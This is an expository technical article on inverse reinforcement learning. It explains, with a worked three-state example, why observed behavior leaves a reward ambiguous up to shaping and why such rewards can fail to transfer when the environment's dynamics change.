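# Identifying rewards by observing behavior across multiple environments and dynamics

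## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical description of an agent's goals, from the agent's observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, an observer starts with a record of an agent's behavior, assumes that the agent pursues some reward reasonably well, and tries to infer that reward. A record from a single environment is always consistent with more than one reward, and much recent theory is about how records from further environments narrow the possibilities.

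The records can cover almost any kind of behavior. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, a Google Maps study in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on that estimate improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and they produced some of the results on what behavior can and cannot reveal.

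### Markov decision processes

Most of the theory models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). These probabilities are called the dynamics, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t.

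The environment consists of the states, actions, dynamics and discount factor. It does not include the reward, so we can ask how the same agent, with the same reward, would behave in a different environment. The demonstrator is the agent whose behavior the observer has a record of.

Authors differ on what the reward may depend on. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists three forms: the state alone, the state and action, or the state, action and next state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that the third form adds nothing to the second within one environment, because averaging r(s,a,s′) over the possible next states gives an equivalent r(s,a). The choice can matter across several environments, because the average is weighted by the transition probabilities and so can change when the dynamics change.

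A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and only then follows π:

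Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summing over next states s′.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. Its values, written V and Q without a superscript, satisfy the Bellman equation, V(s) = max Q(s,a) over the actions a, where Q itself depends on V. The equation has exactly one solution, which can be found by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The optimal policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

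### A three-state example

A very small environment, which we call environment 1, is enough to show most of what can go wrong in IRL. It has three states, A, B and C. In A the agent can take action x, which always leads to B, or action y, which always leads to C. In B and C its only action is to stay. The demonstrator's reward is 1 for each step it spends in B and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.5.

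The value of B is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. (Starting from a guess of 0, the repeated Bellman updates give 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, with the error halving each time.) The value of C is 0. Moving out of A earns nothing by itself, so the two actions there differ only in where they lead:

Q(A,x) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1
Q(A,y) = 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

The agent prefers x, and V(A) = 1.

An observer who sees an exactly optimal agent pick x learns that x is at least as good as y, but not how much better it is. The agent would make the same choice if the reward in B were 1,000 per step, or if the reward in C were 0.99. Its behavior also changes abruptly. If the reward in C rises slowly, the agent's choice stays the same until that reward passes the reward in B, and then it switches. For these reasons, much of the work on identifying rewards assumes a somewhat noisier agent.

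### Soft-optimal policies

The noisier agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy in each state it visits. Entropy, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy that maximizes this sum is the soft-optimal policy.

Its form follows from a short calculation. Fix a state s, take the action values Q(s,a) as given, and look for the probabilities p(a) that maximize

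Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ p(a) log p(a).

The probabilities have to sum to one. Under that constraint, setting the derivatives to zero makes Q(s,a) − λ log p(a) equal to the same number c for every action. Rearranging gives p(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − c)/λ), and the requirement that these sum to one fixes c = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Putting the solution back into the objective shows that c is also the maximum the agent attains, so c is the value of the state. Hence

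π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Here V and Q include the entropy bonus, and the relation Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) still holds. Cao and colleagues note several consequences: every action has positive probability; a larger λ makes the action probabilities more even, while the agent returns to picking the best action as λ shrinks to zero; and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, because Q and V rise by the same amount.

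In environment 1, the agent has no choice to make in B and C, so it gets no bonus there and the action values in A are still 1 and 0. With λ = 1, V(A) = log(e + 1), about 1.31, and the agent takes x with probability exp(1 − 1.31), or 73 percent. That probability is 98 percent with λ = 0.25 and 56 percent with λ = 4.

An observer who knows λ can run this backwards. Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels V, which leaves

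λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

An observer who sees a 73 to 27 split and knows that λ = 1 can therefore infer that x is better than y by 1, whereas the exactly optimal agent's choices showed only which was better. The observer needs to know λ because doubling both λ and every reward doubles V and Q but leaves the policy unchanged. An observer who has to guess λ can recover the reward's scale only relative to that guess.

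Rawat and Rust doubt that people, at least, have a taste for entropy, and they prefer the economists' account. There the agent always takes the action that is best for it at that moment, but part of an action's value comes from a private shock, such as a passing circumstance or mood. The observer cannot see the shock, so the choices look random. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for maxima), the choice probabilities have the same exponential form, with the spread of the shocks in place of λ. Kang proves that when λ = 1 and the shocks average zero, the two accounts give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution over everything an observer could record. The formula therefore does not require a taste for entropy, but it does depend on the shape of the shocks' distribution. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists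 chose the Gumbel distribution largely because it makes the computation easy.

### The inverse problem

In the usual theoretical form of the inverse problem, the observer knows the environment, λ and the demonstrator's policy π, and has to find r.

An observer sees trajectories, which are sequences of states and the actions taken in them, rather than the policy itself. Cao and colleagues therefore separate estimating the policy and dynamics from inferring the reward. Counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state gives an estimate of π, and counting where each action leads gives an estimate of T. Both estimates converge to the truth as the record grows, provided that the demonstrator keeps returning to every state. Environment 1 fails that condition because nothing leads back to A, so an observer there would need many separate runs that start in A. The remaining question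 is how far perfect knowledge of the policy determines the reward. This is a question of logic rather than statistics, so more data from the same environment cannot help answer it.

The problem of inferring a reward from a policy is older than machine learning. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) studied a version of it in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the form that later authors cite, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index serves as a reward. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with quadratic costs and a single control variable. In economics, Sargent (1978) studied a dynamic version based on the demand for labor.

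Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page conference abstract that proposed it partly as a way to model human and animal behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms for choosing one. Choosing requires an extra rule because the set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible heuristic, but the demonstrator's own reward may not have this property.

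### Why the policy alone is not enough

If the aim is to reproduce what the demonstrator does, inferring a reward seems like an unnecessary step. Behavior cloning, the standard alternative, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function directly from states to actions. It does not require the demonstrator to be optimal, or even sensible, which is an advantage when the environment will stay the same.

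A cloned policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose that in the example x now leads to C and y to B. The demonstrator still wants to be in B, so with λ = 1 it now takes y 73 percent of the time. A clone trained in environment 1 still takes x 73 percent of the time and ends up in C, where it gets no reward. More data from environment 1 would not fix this, because a policy specifies how to act in each state but not the reward behind those actions. An observer who knew the reward could recompute Q under the new dynamics and predict the demonstrator's switch to y.

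Arora and Doshi, who credit this argument to Russell, overgeneralize when they say that even slight changes, such as a different amount of noise in the dynamics, will probably make a learned policy unusable. If x in the original example led to B only nine times in ten, and otherwise to C, the demonstrator would take x 71 percent of the time and the clone 73 percent, a difference few people would notice. A clone goes badly wrong when the change alters which actions are good, and it contains no information about when that has happened.

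Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who observed in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes. A model fitted to the old rules therefore tends to fail when a government needs it to predict the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. The rate had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behavior under the high tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. Their model predicts that a lower tax on new cars together with a higher tax on gasoline would leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If Danish car taxes had varied more, a plain statistical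 model might have been enough to predict at least how people would behave. Estimates of preferences are indispensable when a change has no close precedent, or when the question is who gains and who loses.

Robotics is the other standard case. A laboratory can easily vary the mass or friction of the objects on a bench, but each new demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time, so a reward that carried over from one setting to the next would save a great deal of work. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that a reward can do this "in principle". That is true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but a reward that merely fits the demonstrations may not transfer. In a worked example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), a cloned policy produced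 fairly meaningless behavior when moved to a new environment. Planning in the new environment with a reward under which the demonstrations were optimal also produced a policy that bore little relation to the demonstrator's.

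## What behavior in a single environment leaves open

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards under which the observed behavior would be optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) informally describes it as containing every objective that the demonstrator may be optimizing. If the observer's assumptions about the demonstrator are right, the set includes the demonstrator's own reward, but the observed behavior doesn't distinguish that reward from the others. The contents of the set depend heavily on whether the demonstrator is exactly optimal or soft-optimal.

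### Exactly optimal demonstrators

The oldest exact description comes from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where Ng and Russell assumed a reward that depends on the current state alone. Write r as a list of n numbers, one per state. Let P_a be the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes action a in every state, and P_π the same table for an agent that follows the observed policy π. The value of following π satisfies V^π = r + γP_π V^π, and solving for V^π gives

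V^π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. A policy is optimal exactly when the agent can't gain by deviating from it for a single step. The reward for the current step is the same whatever the agent does, so a deviation matters only through where it leads. The observed policy is therefore optimal if and only if

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

with one inequality for each state. Everything here except r is known to the observer, and r enters linearly. Each inequality thus keeps the rewards on one side of a flat boundary. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a lower and an upper limit on the reward in each state, which makes the feasible set a polytope, a solid with flat faces.

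In environment 1, staying in B is worth 2r(B) and staying in C is worth 2r(C), so the inequalities reduce to r(B) ≥ r(C) and place no constraint on r(A). If each of the three rewards lies between 0 and 1, the candidate reward functions form a cube, and seeing the demonstrator choose x rules out half of it.

A constant reward is consistent with any observed behavior. If every state gives a reward of c, every state is worth c/(1 − γ) wherever actions lead, so all the inequalities hold as 0 ≥ 0. The set of rewards that fit the behavior is also convex, so mixing any reward in it with a constant one, in any proportion, gives another reward that fits. The observed behavior therefore puts no lower limit on how much the demonstrator cares about which states it reaches.

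Whether the constant reward belongs in the set depends on what we assume the demonstrator does when actions tie. Ng and Russell's inequalities allow an action that the demonstrator never takes to be exactly as good as the one it does take. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) consider a demonstrator that takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action this demonstrator avoids must be strictly worse, so avoiding even one action rules out the constant reward. This doesn't help much, because rewards arbitrarily close to constant still fit.

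If the reward may depend on the action too, there is an explicit formula for the whole set. Take any reward under which the demonstrator is optimal, and let V be its value function. Each action that the demonstrator takes has Q(s,a) = V(s), and each action it avoids falls short by some gap G(s,a) ≥ 0. Since Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), the reward must be

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − G(s,a).

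Conversely, any V and any nonnegative gaps give a reward that fits. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a version of this result for tasks with a fixed number of steps and credits Metelli and colleagues (2021) with the explicit form for tasks without an end. With n states and k actions, a demonstrator that takes one action per state leaves n values and n(k − 1) gaps open. That makes nk numbers, as many as the reward has. Perfect knowledge of an exactly optimal policy rules out regions of possible rewards, but it doesn't determine any of the reward's numbers or even the difference between any two of them.

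A more recent formulation uses how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action, instead of its policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, call a reward feasible if there is some function v with v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state and action, and if the demonstrator's expected return equals the average of v over its starting states. Any v that satisfies the inequalities is an upper bound on what an agent could earn, so a demonstrator that reaches the bound must be optimal. Checking whether a reward is feasible is then a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so they can't be rescaled. The constant reward is still feasible, with a value of 1/(nk) for each of the nk state-action pairs.

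### Soft-optimal demonstrators

A soft-optimal demonstrator leaves a much thinner set. Its policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), so

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s).

Writing v for the value function and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

Every reward that fits must have this form, with its own value function in place of v. Cao and colleagues proved the less obvious converse, that for any function v, the formula gives exactly one reward, which has v as its value function and π as its soft-optimal policy.

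To see why, pick some v and define r by the formula. The quantity r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) is then equal to λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Put this into the soft Bellman equation, where the value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). The result is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), and since the probabilities sum to 1, the logarithm vanishes and v(s) is left. So v solves the equation. As Kang shows, the soft Bellman equation has only one solution, by the same shrinking of errors as in the ordinary case, so v must be the value function of r. The policy formula then returns π. (Cao and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer route, through inequalities for averages.)

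In environment 1 with λ = 1, the observer sees x 73 percent of the time. Here are three choices of v, and the rewards they produce:

| v(A) | v(B) | v(C) | r for x in A | r for y in A | r in B | r in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.31 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is the demonstrator's actual reward. An agent with the reward in the middle row doesn't care where it ends up and likes doing x. An agent with the reward in the bottom row would rather be in C, but finds y unpleasant enough that it usually goes to B anyway. In all three cases Q(A,x) = 1 and Q(A,y) = 0, so the behavior is identical. Cao and colleagues say the difficulty arises because Q adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes later, and the policy depends only on the total.

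A count shows how much freedom there is. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies k − 1 independent numbers per state, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1, for a total of n(k − 1). The difference is n, one free number for each value v(s). To apply this to environment 1, let both x and y be available in B and C, where either one means staying put. There are then 6 unknowns, 3 observed quantities and 3 free numbers. (With a single action in B and in C, as in the original example, the count is 4 unknowns and 1 observation, which again leaves 3.)

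Economists had this result well before it appeared in machine learning. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two rewards give the same choice probabilities in one environment only if they differ by a term of the form v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), a version of what machine learning researchers call potential shaping. The result also doesn't depend on exactly how the demonstrator plans. Skalse and colleagues found the same ambiguity for an agent that chooses noisily now but evaluates each action as if it would act perfectly from then on. They found a further ambiguity when the reward may also depend on the next state. Raising the reward for one possible next state and lowering it for another leaves behavior unchanged, as long as the average over next states stays the same.

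A robot arm's positions and velocities vary continuously, so the free numbers in its reward can't be counted. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to such cases, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may change from step to step. Two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when their difference h, used as a reward on its own, would give the agent no reason to prefer any action to another. Apart from events that have probability zero, every such h has the form ψ_t(s) − E[ψ_{t+1}(s′)], where ψ_t is any bounded function of the state at step t and ψ is zero after the last step. There is therefore a free function for each step instead of n free numbers. The exception for probability zero is needed because a continuous system almost never passes through any particular point, so changing the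 reward at that point alone has no visible effect.

### Ambiguity that other environments could remove

Some of this freedom doesn't matter. Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, subtracting 1 from each entry of (1, 2, 3, 4) and dividing by 3 gives the equivalent reward (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Adding a constant gives the agent the same extra reward whatever it does, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal.

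Amin and Singh call this freedom representational unidentifiability. No experiment can remove it, but they argue that this doesn't matter because the rewards involved express the same incentives. They also apply the term to constant rewards, which pose a slightly different problem. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent, so it may do anything, including exactly what an agent with strong preferences would do. An algorithm guaranteed to recognize indifference would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences. Their definition of successful identification requires recovering the true reward, up to scale and an added constant, only when that reward is not constant.

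Experimental unidentifiability occurs when the feasible set contains rewards that are not behaviorally equivalent. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a certain goal square. The goal may be the only rewarding square, or there may be another square with a smaller reward that the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to the goal allows. Behavior in the original maze can't distinguish these possibilities, but behavior in a maze with different walls can. In their example, one new layout reveals that the other square is rewarding, and a further layout reveals that the agent prefers it when it is at most 4 steps away and the goal is at least 11 steps away.

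The same division applies to the free numbers of a soft-optimal demonstrator. Adding c to every v(s) adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, so one of the n numbers only shifts the reward by a constant. The other n − 1 may be experimental. Environment 1 has two of these, and they distinguish the agent that wants to be in B from the one that likes doing x. Identifying the reward up to a constant would require observations that fix both.

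This list omits scale because the behavior of a soft-optimal demonstrator with known λ reveals it. If the demonstrator's reward in B were 2 instead of 1, Q(A,x) would exceed Q(A,y) by 2 and the demonstrator would take x 88 percent of the time. A 73 percent share for x rules out both this doubled reward and the constant reward, under which the demonstrator would take x and y equally often. In their analysis of noisy comparisons, Skalse and colleagues warn that this kind of information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

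### Why picking one reward is not identification

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward from the feasible set. In environment 1, Ng and Russell's wide-margin rule assigns 1 to B and 0 to A and C, if state rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the rule's penalty on large rewards is mild. These are the true rewards, but the rule would assign the same ones for a demonstrator that valued C at 0.99.

Amin and Singh measured how large the errors can be in rewards inferred from behavior in a single maze. They simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none, then applied the wide-margin rule. They tried 100 random mazes and a range of penalty strengths. Even with the best combination, the error in the worst square averaged more than 5, over half the largest reward in the maze.

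Maximum entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, starts from a probability model of behavior. A common version assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, adjusted for the dynamics. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to taking λ = 1 and a constant v, which treats the demonstrator as myopic. In environment 1 with v = 0, the method would assign a reward of −0.31 to x, −1.31 to y, and no reward to B or C. It would explain all of the agent's behavior as a preference for x over y. This reward fits the behavior perfectly, but so would the reward obtained from any other v.

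With v = 0 the reward is λ log π(a|s), which contains no information about the demonstrator beyond the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that searching among rewards of this form with the standard maximum causal entropy IRL objective is equivalent to behavior cloning by maximum likelihood. For versions of the method that restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features, they prove that the objective is flat in every direction that leaves the demonstrator's behavior unchanged. Where the search stops along a flat direction depends on the starting point or on any penalty the programmer has added. Bayesian IRL has the same limitation, because all rewards in the feasible set give the data the same probability and so the data don't change their relative odds.

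Economists usually handle the ambiguity openly, by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. That adds n equations, enough to determine the n free numbers. In John Rust's study of bus engine replacement, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its cost is part of the model's specification. If the anchor's payoff is known, fixing it adds information and is a good way to identify a reward. Kang calls fixing an anchor a normalization rather than a restriction, since the model can still represent any preferences. This is true of behavior in the observed environment, but an arbitrary anchor can lead to wrong predictions in other environments. Suppose the reward is set to zero for x in A and for staying in B and C. The data from environment 1 then imply that y has a reward of −1 and all other rewards are zero. An observer who believed this would expect the agent to keep choosing x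 after x and y swapped destinations, but the actual demonstrator would switch to y.

The observer can also report the whole feasible set instead of choosing one reward from it. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how much data it takes to estimate this set when the observer can sample any state and action. For tasks of H steps with S states and A actions, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε², where ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed chance of failure. Sampling every state and action equally often matches that bound up to logarithmic factors. More samples let the observer estimate the set more accurately, but they don't rule out any of the rewards in it.

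## Why shaped rewards agree in one environment and diverge in another

The free numbers v(s) that a soft-optimal policy leaves open have a second description, which makes it easier to see what happens when the environment changes. Let V be the demonstrator's actual value function, and write v as V − Φ. The formula for the rewards that fit then becomes

r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r is the demonstrator's actual reward. Every reward that fits is therefore the true one plus a term built from some function Φ of the state. The term is an averaged form of potential shaping, a technique from ordinary reinforcement learning that provably leaves optimal policies alone. The original technique does so under any dynamics. The averaged form does so only under the dynamics that went into the average, and the literature doesn't always keep the two apart.

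### The shaping theorem

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked how a designer can add rewards to speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. They were not trying to infer anyone's reward. Careless additions can change which behavior is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper with the same title, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

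The remedy is to give each state a potential Φ(s) and to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a move from s to s′. An agent that moves to a state with a higher potential gains, and it pays the gain back if it returns. In Klassen's undiscounted version of the bicycle problem, each step costs 1 and the designer adds 3 for a step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent does best by never arriving. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, the step back costs an extra 3, and the pair of steps costs 2, exactly as it did before the designer intervened.

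The theorem is that for any Φ, a policy is optimal under the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal under the original one. To see why, follow any trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted shaping terms:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second against the third, and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first part shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total is −Φ(s₀), wherever the agent went after s₀. Averaging over trajectories gives, for every policy π,

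V^π(s) falls by Φ(s), and Q^π(s,a) falls by Φ(s).

All actions in a state lose the same amount of value, so their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. A soft-optimal agent's entropy bonus depends on its policy, not its reward, so the agent's behavior doesn't change either.

This argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, because the cancellation happens along each trajectory separately and changing the dynamics only changes how likely each trajectory is. The shaping term does have to use the agent's own discount factor γ.

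*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive number can lead the agent to a policy that is suboptimal under the original reward. In IRL, the observer usually knows the dynamics of the observed environment. A reward only has to explain the behavior under those dynamics, so it can fit without being a shaped version of the true reward in the original sense.

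Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives none but starts with Q estimates based on Φ. Shaping gives the agent a head start in estimating values without changing its goal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is Φ = V, which makes the optimal value of every state zero, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

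### A shaping term and its average

Now suppose the reward can depend only on the state and action. Such a reward can't include the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because the state and action don't determine s′. It can include the term's average over next states, and adding that average gives the expression at the start of this section. We call the result a folded reward because the old transition probabilities are folded into it. In the environment with those probabilities, each action has the same expected reward under the folded reward as under the next-state version, so behavior there can't distinguish them.

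The three-state example shows how they come apart. The demonstrator earns 1 per step in B and nothing elsewhere, and γ = 0.5. Let Φ(C) = −4 and let Φ be zero in A and B. In environment 1, where x leads to B and y to C, the folded reward is

- 0 for x in A
- 0.5 × (−4) = −2 for y in A
- 1 per step in B
- 0.5 × (−4) + 4 = 2 per step in C.

An agent with this reward values B at 2 and C at 4. It still slightly prefers the route to B, because its action values are Q(A,x) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 and Q(A,y) = −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0, the same as the demonstrator's.

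In environment 2, x leads to C and y leads to B. The folded reward still penalizes y by 2, even though y no longer leads to C, so Q(A,x) = 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 and Q(A,y) = −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1. The next-state version penalizes the move from A to C, whichever action causes it, so Q(A,x) = −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0 and Q(A,y) = 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

| Reward | Environment 1: Q for x and y | Environment 2: Q for x and y |
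|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Folded reward | 1 and 0 | 2 and −1 |
| Next-state version | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

With λ = 1, the demonstrator takes x 27 percent of the time in environment 2. The folded reward predicts 95 percent and a cloned policy predicts 73 percent, so in this case an observer would predict the demonstrator's behavior better by cloning its policy than by inferring a reward.

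The size of the error has a simple formula. Call the old dynamics T₁ and the new ones T₂. Adding and subtracting the average of γΦ(s′) under T₂ splits the folded reward into two parts. One is the true reward with the shaping folded in correctly for T₂, which is harmless there. The other is

γ Σ [T₁(s′|s,a) − T₂(s′|s,a)] Φ(s′).

An observer who uses the folded reward in the new environment in effect adds this leftover to the demonstrator's reward. In environment 2, the leftover is +2 for x and −2 for y, which accounts for all of the difference between the true action values and the wrong ones.

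The leftover is zero for any action whose consequences haven't changed, and it is small when the change is small and Φ isn't large. If x leads to B nine times in ten and otherwise to C, while y still leads to C, the leftover for x is 0.2. The folded reward then predicts that the demonstrator takes x 75 percent of the time, when the true figure is 71 percent. But the data from environment 1 don't limit the size of Φ. Setting Φ(C) = 400 would leave the behavior in environment 1 unchanged, but under the same slight change in dynamics the leftover for x would be −20, and the observer would predict y almost every time. The observer therefore can't assume that a small change in dynamics will cause only a small error without some other reason to believe that Φ varies little between states.

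If Φ is the demonstrator's value function V, then v = 0 and the folded reward is λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward has a value of zero in every state, whatever the dynamics, so it follows π everywhere. This shaping is ideal for a learner in the old environment, but the folded reward transfers no better than a policy copied by behavior cloning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a heavily entangled reward, because it depends on which actions were best in the training environment.

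Fu and colleagues use an example much like the one above, also with three states and two swapped actions, to argue for learning rewards that depend on the state alone. But they blur the distinction between the two kinds of shaping. In one theorem, they claim that if the true reward depends only on the state, then any reward that gives the same optimal policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state, even if it is allowed to depend on actions and next states. This is false, because the true reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state and, by the telescoping sum, gives the right policy under all dynamics. The example in their proof is a folded reward, and the conclusion does hold for rewards over states and actions. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) states the problem more precisely, for state-action rewards built with the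 old transition function, which may not match where actions lead in a new environment.

### Other changes that behavior doesn't reveal

Shaping is one of several ways to change a reward without changing the data. Skalse and colleagues catalogue exactly which changes to the reward leave each kind of data an observer might have unchanged, and call these changes the invariances of the data. Anything the observer computes from the data has at least the same invariances, since a calculation can't restore information that its input lacks.

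When rewards may depend on the next state, the other main transformation is redistribution, which shifts reward among next states while keeping the average the same. This average weights each next state by its probability in the observed environment, so transitions that never happen there can have any reward.

The table below lists some of the results for a single fixed environment. "Unreachable moves" are moves the agent can never make, whichever starting state it begins in.

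| What the observer knows exactly | Changes to the reward that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The action values Q | Redistribution |
| The soft-optimal policy | Redistribution and shaping |
| The set of all optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The total reward of each complete trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 in the starting states; any change to unreachable moves |
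| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ equal across the starting states; any change to unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Any change to impossible moves |

The last row shows that some data can distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. If a person can compare a single move with no move, and prefers the move with probability p, the move's reward is λ log(p/(1 − p)), where λ now measures the noise in the person's comparisons. This formula has no unknown Φ term. Watching an agent in an environment doesn't provide this comparison, because the agent always has to do something next.

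Most of this freedom is harmless while the environment stays fixed. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows that two rewards rank all policies in an environment the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, so any reward that fits it also ranks all policies correctly in that environment. The ranking of suboptimal policies matters because learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy.

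The same work defines a family of distances between rewards, none of which is affected by these three changes. A small distance guarantees that an agent which improves its policy according to one reward can't lose much according to the other, and a large distance means that in some case it can lose a lot. Since these distances depend on the dynamics, the same two rewards can be close in one environment and far apart in another. The true reward and the folded one from the example are at distance zero in environment 1. In environment 2 they rank the policies in opposite orders, and their distance is as large as possible.

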